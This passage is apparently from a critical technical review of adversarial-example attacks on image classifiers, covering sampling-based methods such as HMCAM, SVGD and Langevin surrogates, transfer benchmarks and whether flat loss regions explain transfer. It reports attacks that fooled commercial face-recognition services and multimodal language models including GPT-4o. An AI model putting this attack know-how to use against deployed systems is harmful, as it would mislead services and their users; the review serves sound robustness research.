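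DAA did much worse in a broader comparison in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019), which covered several MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. Average robust accuracy was 60.67% under DAA with 50 restarts and 46.07% under PGD with 100 restarts. DAA was the strongest attack in eight cases, but in its worst case it trailed the best attack by 49 percentage points. Zheng and colleagues chose hyperparameters separately for each dataset, and these may not carry over to other models. None of the four attacks in AutoAttack uses interacting particles.

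### Interaction or computation

DAA and PGD took equal numbers of steps and restarts, so extra gradient computations do not explain DAA's gains on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Computing the distances between particles takes little compute compared with running the network. But DAA had an extra hyperparameter to tune, and Gowal's results show that tuning helps plain PGD too. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that switching between loss functions during a PGD run lowers robust accuracy by 1.05 to 1.39 points on average, a larger gain than DAA's on CIFAR-10.

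The experiments only partly show which part of the interaction matters. The discrete-flow version, which shares no gradients, keeps 0.57 of the 0.70-point gain on MNIST and 2.50 of the 2.84 points on Fashion-MNIST. This suggests forces between positions are enough to produce most of the gain. But Zheng and colleagues do not test the blob version without repulsion, vary the number of particles, or replace the interaction with random noise of the same size.

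The noise test would be especially useful because the interaction in the printed blob update is weak. Zheng and colleagues set the kernel width so that two particles at the median distance have K = 1/M. With M = 200 and c = 1.1, if every pair were at that distance, the gradients of the other 199 images would have a combined weight of about 0.0055, while the image's own gradient has a weight of 1. (Closer images count for more. At 0.7 times the median distance, K is 15 times as large.)

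The interaction therefore mainly affects pixels where the image's own gradient is close to zero. Taking the sign still moves those pixels by a full step. They may start to matter in the large MNIST ball once the other pixels have moved, but they probably matter much less in the small CIFAR-10 ball, where the loss is closer to linear. This could explain the difference between the datasets without appealing to the data distribution.

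### Stein variational gradient descent on the ball

To sample perturbations of a single image, all the particles have to be in the same ball. Liu and Wang's method from *Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2016), known as SVGD, can do this. With N particles and the Gibbs distribution as the target, each step is

δᵢ ← Π( δᵢ + (η/N)·Σⱼ K(δᵢ, δⱼ)·[ γ∇L(x+δⱼ, y) + (2/h)(δᵢ − δⱼ) ] )

where η is the step size. Each particle follows a weighted average of all the particles' gradients, while the repulsion keeps them from collapsing onto one peak. Without the projection, this direction reduces the KL divergence from the target fastest among a certain class of smooth movements, as *Stein Variational Gradient Descent as Gradient Flow* (2017) explains. At γ = 1, the sum has the same form as DAA's interaction term, but here it acts on perturbations of one image.

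SVGD needs several particles to work as a sampler. A single particle has nothing to repel it, so it climbs the loss at any temperature. A single Langevin path, by contrast, can produce a random draw. If the SVGD kernel is very narrow, the particles stop interacting and each one climbs to a local peak.

Phan, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Global-Local Regularization Via Distributional Robustness*, use projected SVGD to train models. They look for the worst distribution of perturbations within the ball and add a reward for entropy, which leads to a density proportional to

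exp( γ·[ L(x+δ, y) + κ·s(δ) ] )

Here s(δ) measures how much the perturbation changes the model's predicted probabilities, and κ is its weight. With κ = 0, this is the Gibbs distribution.

A ResNet-18 trained with this method on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy at 8/255 of 53.18% under 200-step PGD and 49.94% under AutoAttack, compared with 52.21% and 49.00% for a PGD-trained network. TRADES, a training method that penalises changes in the model's predictions, scored 53.11% and 49.77%. The small gain over PGD training may not come from SVGD, because the method also penalises changes in predictions and pulls the internal features of perturbed images towards those of clean images with the same label.

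The particles were probably not accurate draws from the stated density either. Phan and colleagues set γ = 0.1, which makes the density almost uniform unless κ is extremely large. Abram's results suggest that training on nearly uniform noise should give little resistance to PGD, but this model resists PGD well. Using a single particle would explain this resistance, but the paper does not give the number of particles for this experiment.

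In other tasks, Phan and colleagues varied the number of particles per image. When they trained on MNIST digits and tested on other digit datasets, average accuracy was 60.82% with one particle and 61.13% with four, a difference well within the variation between runs. In a task with few labelled images, accuracy rose from 88.1% with one particle to 89.4% with eight. But more particles also mean more gradients per image, and they did not compare SVGD with the same number of independent particles. The improvement could therefore come from training on more perturbations rather than from the repulsion between them.

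## A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo attack and its transfer results

Langevin sampling explores the ε-ball slowly because the noise in one step often undoes the previous move. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) gives the perturbation momentum, so it keeps moving in one direction for many steps. Wang, Li, Liu and Lin (2020) used this idea in an attack called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with Accumulated Momentum (HMCAM), designed to produce a sequence of adversarial examples for each image. HMCAM usually fools hidden models more often than momentum PGD does. But it omits the random draw that makes HMC a sampler, and it keeps most of its advantage with the sampling loop switched off.

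### How HMC draws a sample

Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, compares the method to a frictionless puck sliding over a surface of varying height. Here the puck's position is the perturbation δ and the height is −γL(x+δ, y), so high-loss perturbations lie in the valleys. The puck also has a momentum p, with one entry for each pixel value. Its total energy is

H(δ, p) = −γL(x+δ, y) + ½‖p‖²

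Each round of HMC goes as follows:

1. Draw every entry of p from a standard Gaussian.
2. Follow the puck for a fixed number of leapfrog steps of size τ. Each one adds (τ/2)·γ∇L to p, then adds τp to δ, then adds (τ/2)·γ∇L to p again, using the gradient at the new position.
3. Accept the end point with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)). Otherwise stay at the starting point and count it again.

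If the motion were simulated exactly, H would stay constant and the test would accept every end point. Leapfrog steps introduce small errors, so H can change. In one of Neal's examples, H rises by 0.41 along the path, so the chance of acceptance is exp(−0.41), or 66%.

The accept/reject test removes the step-size error that affects plain Langevin sampling. It relies on two properties of leapfrog steps. Reversing the momentum makes the trajectory retrace its path, and a cloud of points (δ, p) can change shape but not volume. *Delayed rejection Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for sampling multiscale distributions* (2021) points out that these properties guarantee the right distribution, while following the true motion closely only keeps rejections rare. Projection breaks both properties because it sends many points to the same place on the boundary. Neal instead reflects any pixel value that hits the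 boundary and reverses its momentum.

With a single leapfrog step per round, the new position is δ + (τ²γ/2)∇L + τp. This is a Langevin step with h = τ²γ/2, and Robey derives his own Langevin attack from the same leapfrog rule. HMC's advantage comes from longer paths, since 100 steps in one direction go ten times as far as 100 random ones. For a target with n independent coordinates, Neal estimates that the number of steps per nearly independent draw grows as n^(1/4) with long paths and n^(1/3) with single steps. Going from a CIFAR-10 image to an ImageNet image with 49 times as many values would therefore multiply the number of steps by 2.6 with long paths and by 3.7 with single steps. Long paths do not solve the problem of separate peaks, though. *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) notes that HMC still struggles to jump across energy barriers.

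Without the random momentum in step 1, the method would be an optimiser. If the puck started every round at rest, its total energy would be −γL at the starting point. Kinetic energy cannot be negative, so exact motion could never take the loss below its starting value, and the loss could only rise or stay the same from one round to the next.

### What HMCAM changes

HMCAM runs an inner loop of T steps and repeats it S times. Within the loop it keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient, both starting at zero:

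v ← β₁v + (1 − β₁)∇L

e ← β₂e + (1 − β₂)(∇L)²

The attack moves each pixel value in the direction of v and divides the step by √e, using the largest e so far in the loop. This closely resembles Adam, a standard optimiser for training neural networks. The printed formula also divides the step size by |v|, which makes the steps larger near an optimum because |v| shrinks there, although Wang and colleagues write that it makes them smaller. A cap of ε on the step size limits this increase.

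At the end of each inner loop, HMCAM accepts or rejects the new point, resets both averages to zero and starts again.

Wang and colleagues recognise that v depends on the current perturbation, whereas HMC treats position and momentum as independent. They argue that averaging weakens this dependence because the current gradient has a weight of only 1 − β₁, but the other gradients in the average come from earlier points on the same path. HMC requires the starting momentum to be random and independent of the position, though it does not require independence along the path. HMCAM always starts the momentum at zero, so the only random step is the accept test, apart from any randomness in the initial perturbation. If the test rejects a point, the next inner loop starts from the same place with the same zero averages and proposes the same point again.

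The usual accept rule does not apply to this motion either. Multiplying v by β₁ shrinks the volume of a cloud of momenta. With β₁ = 0.9 and 3,072 pixel values, one step shrinks it by a factor of about 10^141. Neal describes a valid way to keep part of the old momentum:

p ← b·p + √(1 − b²)·w

where b lies between −1 and 1 and w is fresh Gaussian noise. The noise restores the spread that multiplying by b removes. HMCAM adds more gradient instead.

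### FGSM and PGD as special cases

Wang and colleagues present FGSM, PGD and momentum PGD as special cases of HMC. The connection is real but requires a different kinetic energy, Σ|pᵢ|. *Nonparametric Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2021) explains that each momentum entry must then follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The velocity becomes sign(p), so every pixel value moves at the same speed.

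*Hamiltonian zigzag sampler got more momentum than its Markovian counterpart* (Nishimura, Zhang and Suchard, 2021) proves that this motion preserves the target distribution if the energy is smooth enough. A valid sampler can therefore use signed steps, even though adding noise to signed gradient steps generally gives the wrong distribution. The zigzag sampler instead takes the sign of the momentum, which adds up the full gradients and so retains their sizes.

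Now start this motion at rest. After one step the momentum is a multiple of the gradient, and the perturbation moves along sign(∇L), which is FGSM. Setting the momentum back to zero before every step gives PGD. Letting it build up gives momentum PGD with μ = 1, the value Wang and colleagues use, except that momentum PGD first divides each gradient by its ℓ1 norm. The attacks compare with HMC as follows:

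| Method | Momentum at the start of a path | Steps per path | Accept test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Zero | 1 | No |
| PGD | Zero | 1, repeated | No |
| Momentum PGD | Zero | All | No |
| AI-FGSM (HMCAM with S = 1) | Zero | All | No |
| HMCAM | Zero | T, repeated S times | Yes |
| HMC | Random | Many | Yes |

FGSM and PGD are special cases of HMC only in the sense that gradient ascent is a special case of Langevin sampling. In both cases, the sampler's randomness must be removed to get the optimisation method.

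### The distribution HMCAM is supposed to sample

The target distribution that Wang and colleagues state also conflicts with their algorithm. They define it as the posterior p(y|x̃)·p(x̃|x), where x̃ is the perturbed image. If y is the true label and L is the cross-entropy loss, p(y|x̃) equals exp(−L), so this density favours perturbations that the model still classifies correctly, whereas the algorithm moves towards higher loss. The formula would suit a targeted attack, with y as the target label, but the main experiments are untargeted.

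The potential energy in their training algorithm is minus its objective, which is the sign the attack needs. With the cross-entropy loss as the objective, this would give the Gibbs distribution at γ = 1. But draws at γ = 1 are close to uniform noise, even on a fragile CIFAR-10 model. If the loss is linear with gradient entries of size 1, FGSM at ε = 2/255 would raise it by 24, while a draw would raise it by only about 0.06 on average. HMCAM's high success rates are therefore evidence that it does not sample from this distribution.

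### Transfer between CIFAR-10 networks

The main experiment uses four ordinarily trained networks (ResNet32, VGG16, ResNeXt-29 and DenseNet-121) and one adversarially trained ResNet32. The ball is small (ε = 2/255), and every attack except FGSM takes 100 steps. HMCAM splits these into two inner loops of 50, while AI-FGSM runs a single loop of 100, so the two attacks differ only in HMCAM's halfway reset and accept tests. In the table, arrows point from surrogate to target, and the figures are success rates in per cent, with averages calculated from the individual results.

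| Surrogate → target | PGD | Momentum PGD | AI-FGSM | HMCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32, white-box | 98.12 | 98.93 | 98.76 | 98.76 |
| ResNet32 → VGG16 | 34.92 | 37.89 | 42.23 | 42.69 |
| VGG16, white-box | 80.55 | 83.64 | 86.76 | 93.29 |
| VGG16 → ResNet32 | 59.39 | 64.02 | 64.77 | 68.60 |
| VGG16 → ResNeXt | 50.50 | 54.95 | 53.38 | 55.39 |
| VGG16 → DenseNet | 55.72 | 60.48 | 59.45 | 62.70 |
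| Average of all 12 pairs of ordinary networks | 52.7 | 57.2 | 59.2 | 60.4 |
| Average on the adversarially trained network | 5.6 | 8.4 | 10.7 | 11.2 |

HMCAM transfers better than momentum PGD in all 12 pairs of ordinary networks, by 3.2 points on average. AI-FGSM alone accounts for 2.0 of these points. On the adversarially trained network, AI-FGSM accounts for 2.3 of the 2.8 points that HMCAM gains.

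The second loop helps mainly when VGG16 is the surrogate. In that case, HMCAM beats AI-FGSM by 3.0 points on average, and AI-FGSM is slightly worse than momentum PGD. With the other three surrogates, the second loop adds only 0.6 points, and it makes the attack from ResNeXt to VGG16 very slightly worse (42.53% against 42.73%).

VGG16 is also the only surrogate on which the white-box attacks had much room to improve. AI-FGSM fails on 13% of its images and HMCAM on 7%. AI-FGSM divides by the largest average squared gradient so far, so one period of steep gradients keeps later steps small. HMCAM resets this maximum after 50 steps, which probably helps by restarting a stalled optimiser. If so, better optimisation on the surrogate explains at least part of the improvement in transfer. Running AI-FGSM with a reset but no accept test would help test this explanation, as would a version with truly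 random starting momentum.

Comparing AI-FGSM with momentum PGD does not isolate the effect of step adaptation either. AI-FGSM scales the steps for each pixel value, but it also gives older gradients less weight, whereas momentum PGD with μ = 1 does not discount them. Wang and colleagues varied the step size and found that their attack beat momentum PGD at both small and large step sizes. They ran that test with S = 1, so the attack it calls "HMCAM" is AI-FGSM.

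The paper's text greatly overstates HMCAM's advantage in one comparison. For perturbations crafted on ResNeXt and tested on DenseNet, it gives success rates of 42.53% for momentum PGD and 78.37% for HMCAM, but the results table lists 76.55% for momentum PGD. The 42.53% figure is HMCAM's own success rate on VGG16.

### Ensembles, defended models and face recognition

An attacker can also craft one perturbation against several surrogates at once. Wang and colleagues held out each network in turn and attacked it with perturbations crafted on the rest. On the four ordinary networks, the average success rate was 74.8% for momentum PGD, 76.6% for AI-FGSM and 77.4% for HMCAM. Using an ensemble made a much larger difference than choosing between these attacks. When VGG16 was the held-out target, HMCAM succeeded 57.43% of the time with the ensemble and at most 42.69% with any single surrogate.

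HMCAM's largest gain over momentum PGD was on the adversarially trained network, where the attack success rates were 13.88% for PGD, 21.23% for momentum PGD, 28.31% for AI-FGSM and 30.11% for HMCAM. Here too, AI-FGSM achieved about 80% of HMCAM's lead over momentum PGD without the second loop.

They also attacked three adversarially trained ImageNet networks, two of which belonged to the winning defence in a 2018 competition. These were targeted white-box attacks with ε = 16/255. On the plain ResNet152, the success rates were:

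| Steps | PGD | Momentum PGD | DAA | HMCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.48 | 4.01 | 4.23 | 17.29 |
| 100 | 31.04 | 24.63 | 27.31 | 35.07 |

HMCAM's lead over PGD falls from 12 points to 4 as the number of steps grows, and the pattern is much the same on the other two networks. The lead seems to come from faster optimisation, perhaps because HMCAM takes longer steps early on. PGD with a step size of 1/255, for example, could not reach the edge of this ball from its centre in ten steps. The particle attack DAA did worse than PGD on all three networks.

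A test on commercial face-recognition services used ten pairs of faces and a local surrogate model. The attackers generated five perturbations for each pair and counted a success only if all five made the service recognise the chosen celebrity. HMCAM succeeded on eight pairs against Clarifai, two against Amazon's service and one against Microsoft's. A method from the 2018 competition succeeded on three pairs against Clarifai and none against the other two. The services are clearly vulnerable to transfer attacks, but ten pairs are too few for a precise comparison. Success with all five perturbations is also weak evidence of variety, because five nearly identical ones would usually succeed or fail together.

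### Does HMCAM produce more varied examples?

Wang and colleagues tested variety indirectly, through training. HMCAM generated S perturbations for each of 50 CIFAR-10 training images, while FGSM, iterated FGSM and PGD each perturbed 50·S different images. They added the perturbed images to the training set, retrained the network and attacked it with momentum PGD. HMCAM gave comparable robustness with up to 100 times fewer original images, and they conclude that it captures the distribution of adversarial examples.

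The total budget was 100 steps per image, so at S = 100 each inner loop is a single step and the 100 "samples" are successive points on one path. The experiment shows that many perturbations of one image can partly replace more images. Without a comparison to PGD on the same 50 images, using either random restarts or the points along its path, it does not show that HMCAM's perturbations are especially varied. Wang and colleagues also did not measure the distances between them.

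### Contrastive adversarial training

The same work proposes a training method, contrastive adversarial training (CAT). It is based on contrastive divergence, which trains probability models with sampling chains that run for only a few steps. CAT moves the perturbations K steps, updates the network, and then continues from the same perturbations instead of starting again. This assumes that the old perturbations are still useful because one update changes the network very little. CAT also changes the training objective, which in effect adjusts each label by how much the model's prediction has just changed.

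The table compares CAT with training on 10-step PGD perturbations, for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Accuracy is in per cent and robust accuracy is under 20-step PGD:

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD | 84.96 | 41.58 | 132 |
| ResNet-18 | CAT | 81.54 | 49.37 | 114 |
| Wide ResNet-34 | PGD | 87.11 | 48.4 | 2,602 |
| Wide ResNet-34 | CAT | 85.39 | 53.3 | 672 |

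On ImageNet at 4/255, CAT's robust accuracy was within a point of PGD training's, in a third of the time. The time saving is plausible because CAT reuses its perturbations. The gain in robustness is less certain, since the baseline for the ResNet-18 is weak. Phan's group used a PGD-trained ResNet-18 as a baseline, and it did better than CAT even under 200 steps of PGD, though the training settings differed. The tests also include only PGD, momentum PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. CAT's adjusted labels could make the loss harder for gradient attacks to increase, and a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack would help rule that out.

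## Transfer attacks that use random sampling

HMCAM leaves out almost all of a sampler's randomness, so its transfer results are little evidence of whether random draws help. In theory they should, because at a finite temperature the Gibbs distribution gives a wide region of high loss more probability than a narrow region with equally high loss, and a perturbation from a wide region may still work on the hidden target despite its differences from the surrogate. Most transfer attacks use randomness differently. They average gradients at random points near the current perturbation, fit a simple distribution to the perturbations, or sample the surrogate models.

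### Why a wide peak might transfer

Suppose the surrogate's loss has two peaks inside the ball, in 100 dimensions. Near each peak, the loss falls by kδ²/2 at a distance δ from the top in any one direction. One peak is 0.1 lower than the other, but its curvature k is 1.1 times smaller in every direction. A peak's weight under the Gibbs distribution is proportional to exp(γ·height)·det(H)^(−1/2), so the odds in favour of the flatter peak are

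1.1⁵⁰·exp(−0.1γ)

At γ = 10 the odds are about 43 to 1 for the flatter peak, and at γ = 100 they are about 190 to 1 against it. They are even at γ ≈ 48. (PGD from random starts also favours wide peaks to some extent, because more starting points lie on their slopes.)

Whether the flatter peak works better on the target depends on how the two models differ. Suppose, for simplicity, that the target's loss is the surrogate's loss shifted by a distance s in every direction. The shift lowers the loss at the flatter peak by 50ks² and at the sharper one by 55ks². The flatter peak is therefore better on the target only if the shift lowers its loss by more than 1, which requires the models to differ a lot. An attacker who cannot inspect the target does not know s.

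The loss at a single draw is also lower than at the top of the peak, on average by 1/(2γ) for each direction, or 50/γ in total. At γ = 48 this shortfall is about 1.05, ten times the difference in height between the peaks. With 3,072 pixel values, the odds are even at γ ≈ 1,460, and the average shortfall is again about 1.05. An attacker could avoid it by using the draw only to choose a peak and then climbing to the top without noise.

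The formula for the odds assumes that both peaks are much narrower than the ball. For ε = 8/255 and γ = 10, the spread of the draws in each direction is below a third of ε only if k exceeds about 900. Such a peak would be very tall, since the loss would have to fall by about 45 between the top and a point ε away in all 100 directions.

Peaks on the boundary weaken the argument further. Where the loss is still rising at the boundary, the weight depends on the slope, not the curvature. Dividing the slope by 1.1 in each of 100 directions multiplies the weight by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. But a gentle slope doesn't protect a perturbation from small shifts as low curvature does. At an interior peak, a small shift in any direction lowers the loss. On a straight slope, a shift raises the loss as often as it lowers it, so the average change in loss is zero however steep the slope is. The Gibbs distribution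 would still give much more weight to the gentle slope, which may just be a place where the perturbation has raised the loss less.

### Averaging gradients around the current point

The simplest use of randomness is to compute the gradient at several random points instead of one. Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, add this to the momentum attack. At each step, their method draws N = 20 points uniformly from a cube around the current image, averages their gradients and subtracts the gradient at the image itself. They call this difference the gradient variance, although it is not a variance in the statistical sense. The next step adds this difference to the new gradient before updating the momentum.

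If the image moves little between steps, the sum is close to the average gradient over the cube, which is the gradient of a blurred loss where each point takes the average loss of its neighbourhood. If the cube extends a distance b in each direction, blurring lowers an interior peak in n dimensions by nkb²/6, so it lowers wide peaks less than narrow ones. In the example above, the flatter peak becomes the higher one once blurring lowers it by more than 1, the same threshold as for a shift.

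Blurring has two advantages over a draw from the Gibbs distribution. The attacker climbs to the top of the blurred peak, so the final perturbation has no sampling noise to lower the loss. Wang and He also use b = 1.5ε, so the cube extends outside the ε-ball and covers both sides of a peak that the boundary cuts off.

On ImageNet, with ε = 16/255, ten steps and Inception v3 as the surrogate, variance tuning raised the average transfer rate to three ordinary networks from 40.6% for the momentum attack to 66.7%. On three adversarially trained networks, the rate rose from 10.7% to 27.2%. However, variance tuning computes 210 gradients per image, while the momentum attack computes only 10. It computes the extra gradients at points drawn from a uniform distribution that does not depend on the loss, so it does not sample from a Gibbs distribution.

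Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, argue that such uniform draws waste effort because many of them land in unhelpful directions. Their method (GGS) also computes 20 gradients per step, but each one helps to choose the next point:

zᵢ = x + δ + |r|·sign(gᵢ₋₁)

Here gᵢ₋₁ is the gradient at the previous point, and each entry of |r| is uniform between 0 and 2ε. The previous gradient therefore sets the direction, and only the distance is random. All 20 points start from the same δ. The attack adds up their gradients, updates the momentum and takes one signed step. Near a narrow peak, a point may overshoot the top, and its gradient then points back and cancels part of the sum. On a wide slope the gradients point in similar directions, which could explain why the method favours wide regions.

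Niu and colleagues tested it at ε = 16/255 with ten steps. The table gives the average transfer rate in per cent over eight hidden networks, three of them adversarially trained. It excludes the surrogate, which their published averages include. PGN is a 2023 attack that averages gradients at random neighbours and penalises steep gradients.

| Surrogate | Momentum attack | Variance tuning | PGN | GGS |
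|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.6 | 48.1 | 73.8 | 79.9 |
| Inception v3 | 33.3 | 46.1 | 58.6 | 65.4 |
| ViT-B (a vision transformer) | 43.2 | 53.9 | 72.3 | 81.3 |

An ablation on ResNet-50 separates the effect of averaging gradients from that of guiding the draws. Averaging over 20 uniformly drawn neighbours gives a rate of 63.7%, more than double that of the momentum attack, but requires 20 times as many gradients. Guiding the draws by the last gradient adds another 16 points without requiring more gradients. Guiding them by the running sum of all the gradients in the step instead lowers the rate from 63.7% to 58.8%. Niu and colleagues attribute this drop to early, unreliable gradients, which keep influencing every later point.

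Targeted attacks still rarely transfer. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the hidden networks assign the attacker's label to 8.5% of the images perturbed by GGS, compared with 1.5% for PGN and almost none for the momentum attack.

They also crafted perturbations on all three surrogates together and tested the perturbed images on five multimodal language models, including GPT-4o. The models' average accuracy fell from 79.2% on clean images to 74.7% under the momentum attack, 56.8% under PGN and 47.5% under GGS. GGS uses its random points only to compute gradients and still moves the perturbation by signed steps with no added noise, so it does not sample from a Gibbs distribution either.

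### Fitting a distribution to the perturbations

The Asymptotically Normal Distribution Attack (ANDA), presented at CVPR 2024, comes closer to a posterior over perturbations. It uses stochastic gradient ascent, computing each gradient on a randomly altered copy of the image. Near a peak of the loss, such a process keeps moving around instead of settling at one point, and its positions approximately follow a Gaussian distribution. ANDA estimates this distribution, and its ensemble version combines several runs.

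The Gaussian matches the Gibbs distribution around the peak only if the gradient noise has the same variance in every direction and the steps follow the raw gradient, not its sign. If that variance is c and the step size is h, each step adds noise with standard deviation s = h√c, and the formula 2h/s² gives an inverse temperature of 2/(hc). But altering an image usually makes some parts of the gradient noisier than others, so different directions have different temperatures. ANDA therefore approximates the distribution of its own noisy search, which need not be the Gibbs distribution at any γ.

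In Niu and colleagues' experiments, ANDA's transfer rate from ResNet-50 averaged 60.3% over the eight hidden networks, 12 points higher than variance tuning but slightly lower than plain averaging over random neighbours.

### Sampling the surrogate's weights

An attacker who faces a hidden target is uncertain about the model. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, start from this uncertainty. If the target's weights θ are a random draw from the posterior given the training data, the best perturbation minimises the average probability of the true label over that posterior. This gives the attacker a reason to sample models but not perturbations, since the solution is a single perturbation.

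One transfer attack draws its models with a cyclical form of Langevin dynamics, which samples the weights θ instead of the perturbation δ and favours weights with low training loss. The sampler repeatedly raises the learning rate, which moves the weights out of one low-loss region and lets them settle in another. Each of five cycles yields three models. The attack then takes 50 steps without a random start and uses one model's gradient at each step, so crafting a perturbation takes no more computation than attacking a single network.

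The ImageNet experiments used ε = 4/255. When surrogate and target were both ResNet-50 networks, the transfer rates were:

| Surrogate | Passes through the training data | Transfer rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 130 | 57.94 |
| Langevin samples | 225 | 90.82 |
| Two independent networks | 260 | 75.06 |
| Five independent networks | 650 | 93.32 |
| Fifteen independent networks | 1,950 | 98.46 |

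For a similar amount of training, the sampled models are much better surrogates than two independent networks. Independent networks do better still if the attacker can train enough of them.

Gubri and colleagues also held out each of five architectures in turn and crafted perturbations on the other four. The average transfer rate on ImageNet was 89.8% with Langevin samples and 66.8% with one ordinary network per architecture. On CIFAR-10, Langevin samples raised the rate by less, from 73.2% to 79.6%. Four ordinary networks per architecture reached 83.4% on CIFAR-10, with four times the training.

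The paper's largest gain, from 49.0% to 93.5% on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 ball, is weaker evidence about the effect of diversity. The paper attributes its largest gains to gradients that vanish on ordinary networks but not on the sampled ones, so the sampled models may help partly because they are less confident.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, replace Langevin sampling with a Gaussian distribution around one network's weights. They draw new weights at every step of the attack, as if there were infinitely many surrogates. On CIFAR-10 they used a ResNet-18 surrogate, six targets with other architectures and ε = 4/255. The average transfer rate rose in stages:

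- With fixed weights it was 43.1%.
- Adding Gaussian noise to the existing weights, without any further training, raised it to 57.4%.
- Fine-tuning the network so that its training loss stays low even under harmful changes to the weights raised it to 79.0%.
- Estimating the spread of the Gaussian from the path the weights take during training raised it to 83.4%.

On ImageNet, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ε = 8/255, the full method had an average success rate of 91.3% against ten hidden networks. The same 50-step attack run on the original network averaged 27.7%. The strongest baseline, LGV, which collects surrogates while training at a high learning rate, averaged 72.3%.

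Li and colleagues also report beating Gubri's method by 13 to 30 percentage points on five networks at ε = 4/255. They took Gubri's figures from a 2022 version, which gives a transfer rate to ResNet-50 of 78.7%. The preprint gives 90.8%, which would reduce the lead on that network from 18 points to 6.

Gubri's attack uses Langevin sampling to approximate a Gibbs distribution over model weights that favours those with low training loss. Li's attack uses a Gaussian, which approximates the same kind of posterior more roughly. Both attacks still choose the perturbation by gradient ascent.

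### Rankings under one protocol

These studies use different targets and values of ε, so their transfer rates are not comparable. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) review more than a hundred transfer attacks and test many of them under the same conditions, with 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures, ε = 16/255 and, for untargeted attacks, ten steps. The table covers attacks crafted on ResNet-50 and averages their success rates over the 12 hidden targets (seven ordinary networks and five defences).

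| Attack | What it adds | Average transfer rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD without a random start | Nothing | 21.7 |
| Momentum attack | Past gradients | 33.1 |
| GNP | Penalty on steep gradients | 38.9 |
| Variance tuning | Gradients at random neighbours | 48.8 |
| RAP | Worst-case change to the image before each gradient | 49.8 |
| ANDA | Gaussian fitted to the perturbations | 59.3 |
| GRA | Random neighbours, with smaller steps where gradient signs flip | 65.4 |
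| PGN | Random neighbours and a penalty on steep gradients | 68.2 |
| MEF | Neighbours chosen to approximate the worst nearby points | 75.7 |
| OPS | Random image transformations and perturbations | 90.4 |

Every attack in the benchmark's table that computes gradients at random neighbours or on random transformations transfers much better than the momentum attack. The protocol fixes the number of steps but not the number of gradients per step, so part of the gap comes from extra computation. Wang and colleagues note that several attacks published after variance tuning do worse than it does, which they attribute to unfair comparisons in the original papers.

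The average also hides how little the attacks achieve against the defences. On an adversarially trained network, the success rate is 39.7% for PGD without a random start, 47.6% for MEF and 60.9% for OPS. The benchmark counts every misclassified image as a success, and much of the 39.7% is probably images the network would misclassify without an attack.

The comparison does not include GGS. In its own paper, GGS beats PGN by 6 points when attacks are transferred from ResNet-50. MEF beats PGN by 7.5 points in this comparison, but the target models differ, so the two margins do not establish whether GGS or MEF is stronger.

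In a separate test with four surrogate networks, Li's Bayesian surrogates average 63.0% on the nine remaining targets, compared with 52.2% for an ordinary ensemble and 44.4% for LGV. MEF reaches 69.7% on the same targets with ResNet-50 as its only surrogate. So sampling weights helps, but choosing the gradients well on one network can help as much or more.

### Whether flatness causes transfer

The evidence that flatness helps transfer is mainly correlational. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024), which introduced MEF, ranks nine attacks by their transfer rates and by the flatness of the surrogate's loss around their perturbations. On Inception v3, the rank correlation between transfer rate and the standard deviation of the nearby loss is −1, meaning that attacks with a lower standard deviation always transferred better. When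 flatness is measured by the slope of the loss instead, the correlation is −0.87.

The perfect match among nine attacks is unlikely to be chance and more plausibly has a common cause. Averaging many gradients makes the search steadier, which could improve both flatness and transfer without one causing the other. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), which introduced PGN, reports that flat maxima help transfer but acknowledges that no theory connects the two.

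Two later analyses supply some theory, and neither makes flatness sufficient. Fan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transferability Bound Theory*, derive a bound on transfer and use it to challenge the belief that flatter examples transfer better. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) derives a bound of roughly this form:

failure on targets ≤ failure on surrogates + sharpness + difference between surrogates and targets + constants

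Flatness lowers the second term on the right, but the third can still be large. The right side is also only an upper limit on the failure rate, so lowering it does not guarantee that the failure rate goes down.

The benchmark allows a rough test of the two explanations. GNP and PGN both penalise steep gradients, but PGN also averages over random neighbours, and its transfer rate is 29 points higher. In Niu's experiments, PGN beats averaging alone by 10 points. So the penalty seems to help when the attack also averages gradients, but the averaging seems to matter more. RAP, which explicitly searches for flat regions, barely beats variance tuning, though ten steps may be too few for it.

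Averaging also smooths the loss and favours wide peaks, so even this comparison cannot rule out flatness as the cause. A cleaner experiment would compare perturbations with the same surrogate loss, computed using the same number of gradients, to test whether those at flatter peaks transfer more often.

### Drawing the image itself from a learned distribution

The benchmark's untargeted comparisons do not include a Langevin sampler of perturbations, so they do not test the two-peak argument. A direct test would compare transfer from the same steps with and without noise, at several values of γ. If the argument is right, transfer should be best at some intermediate temperature, where draws still favour wide peaks but their loss has not dropped too far.

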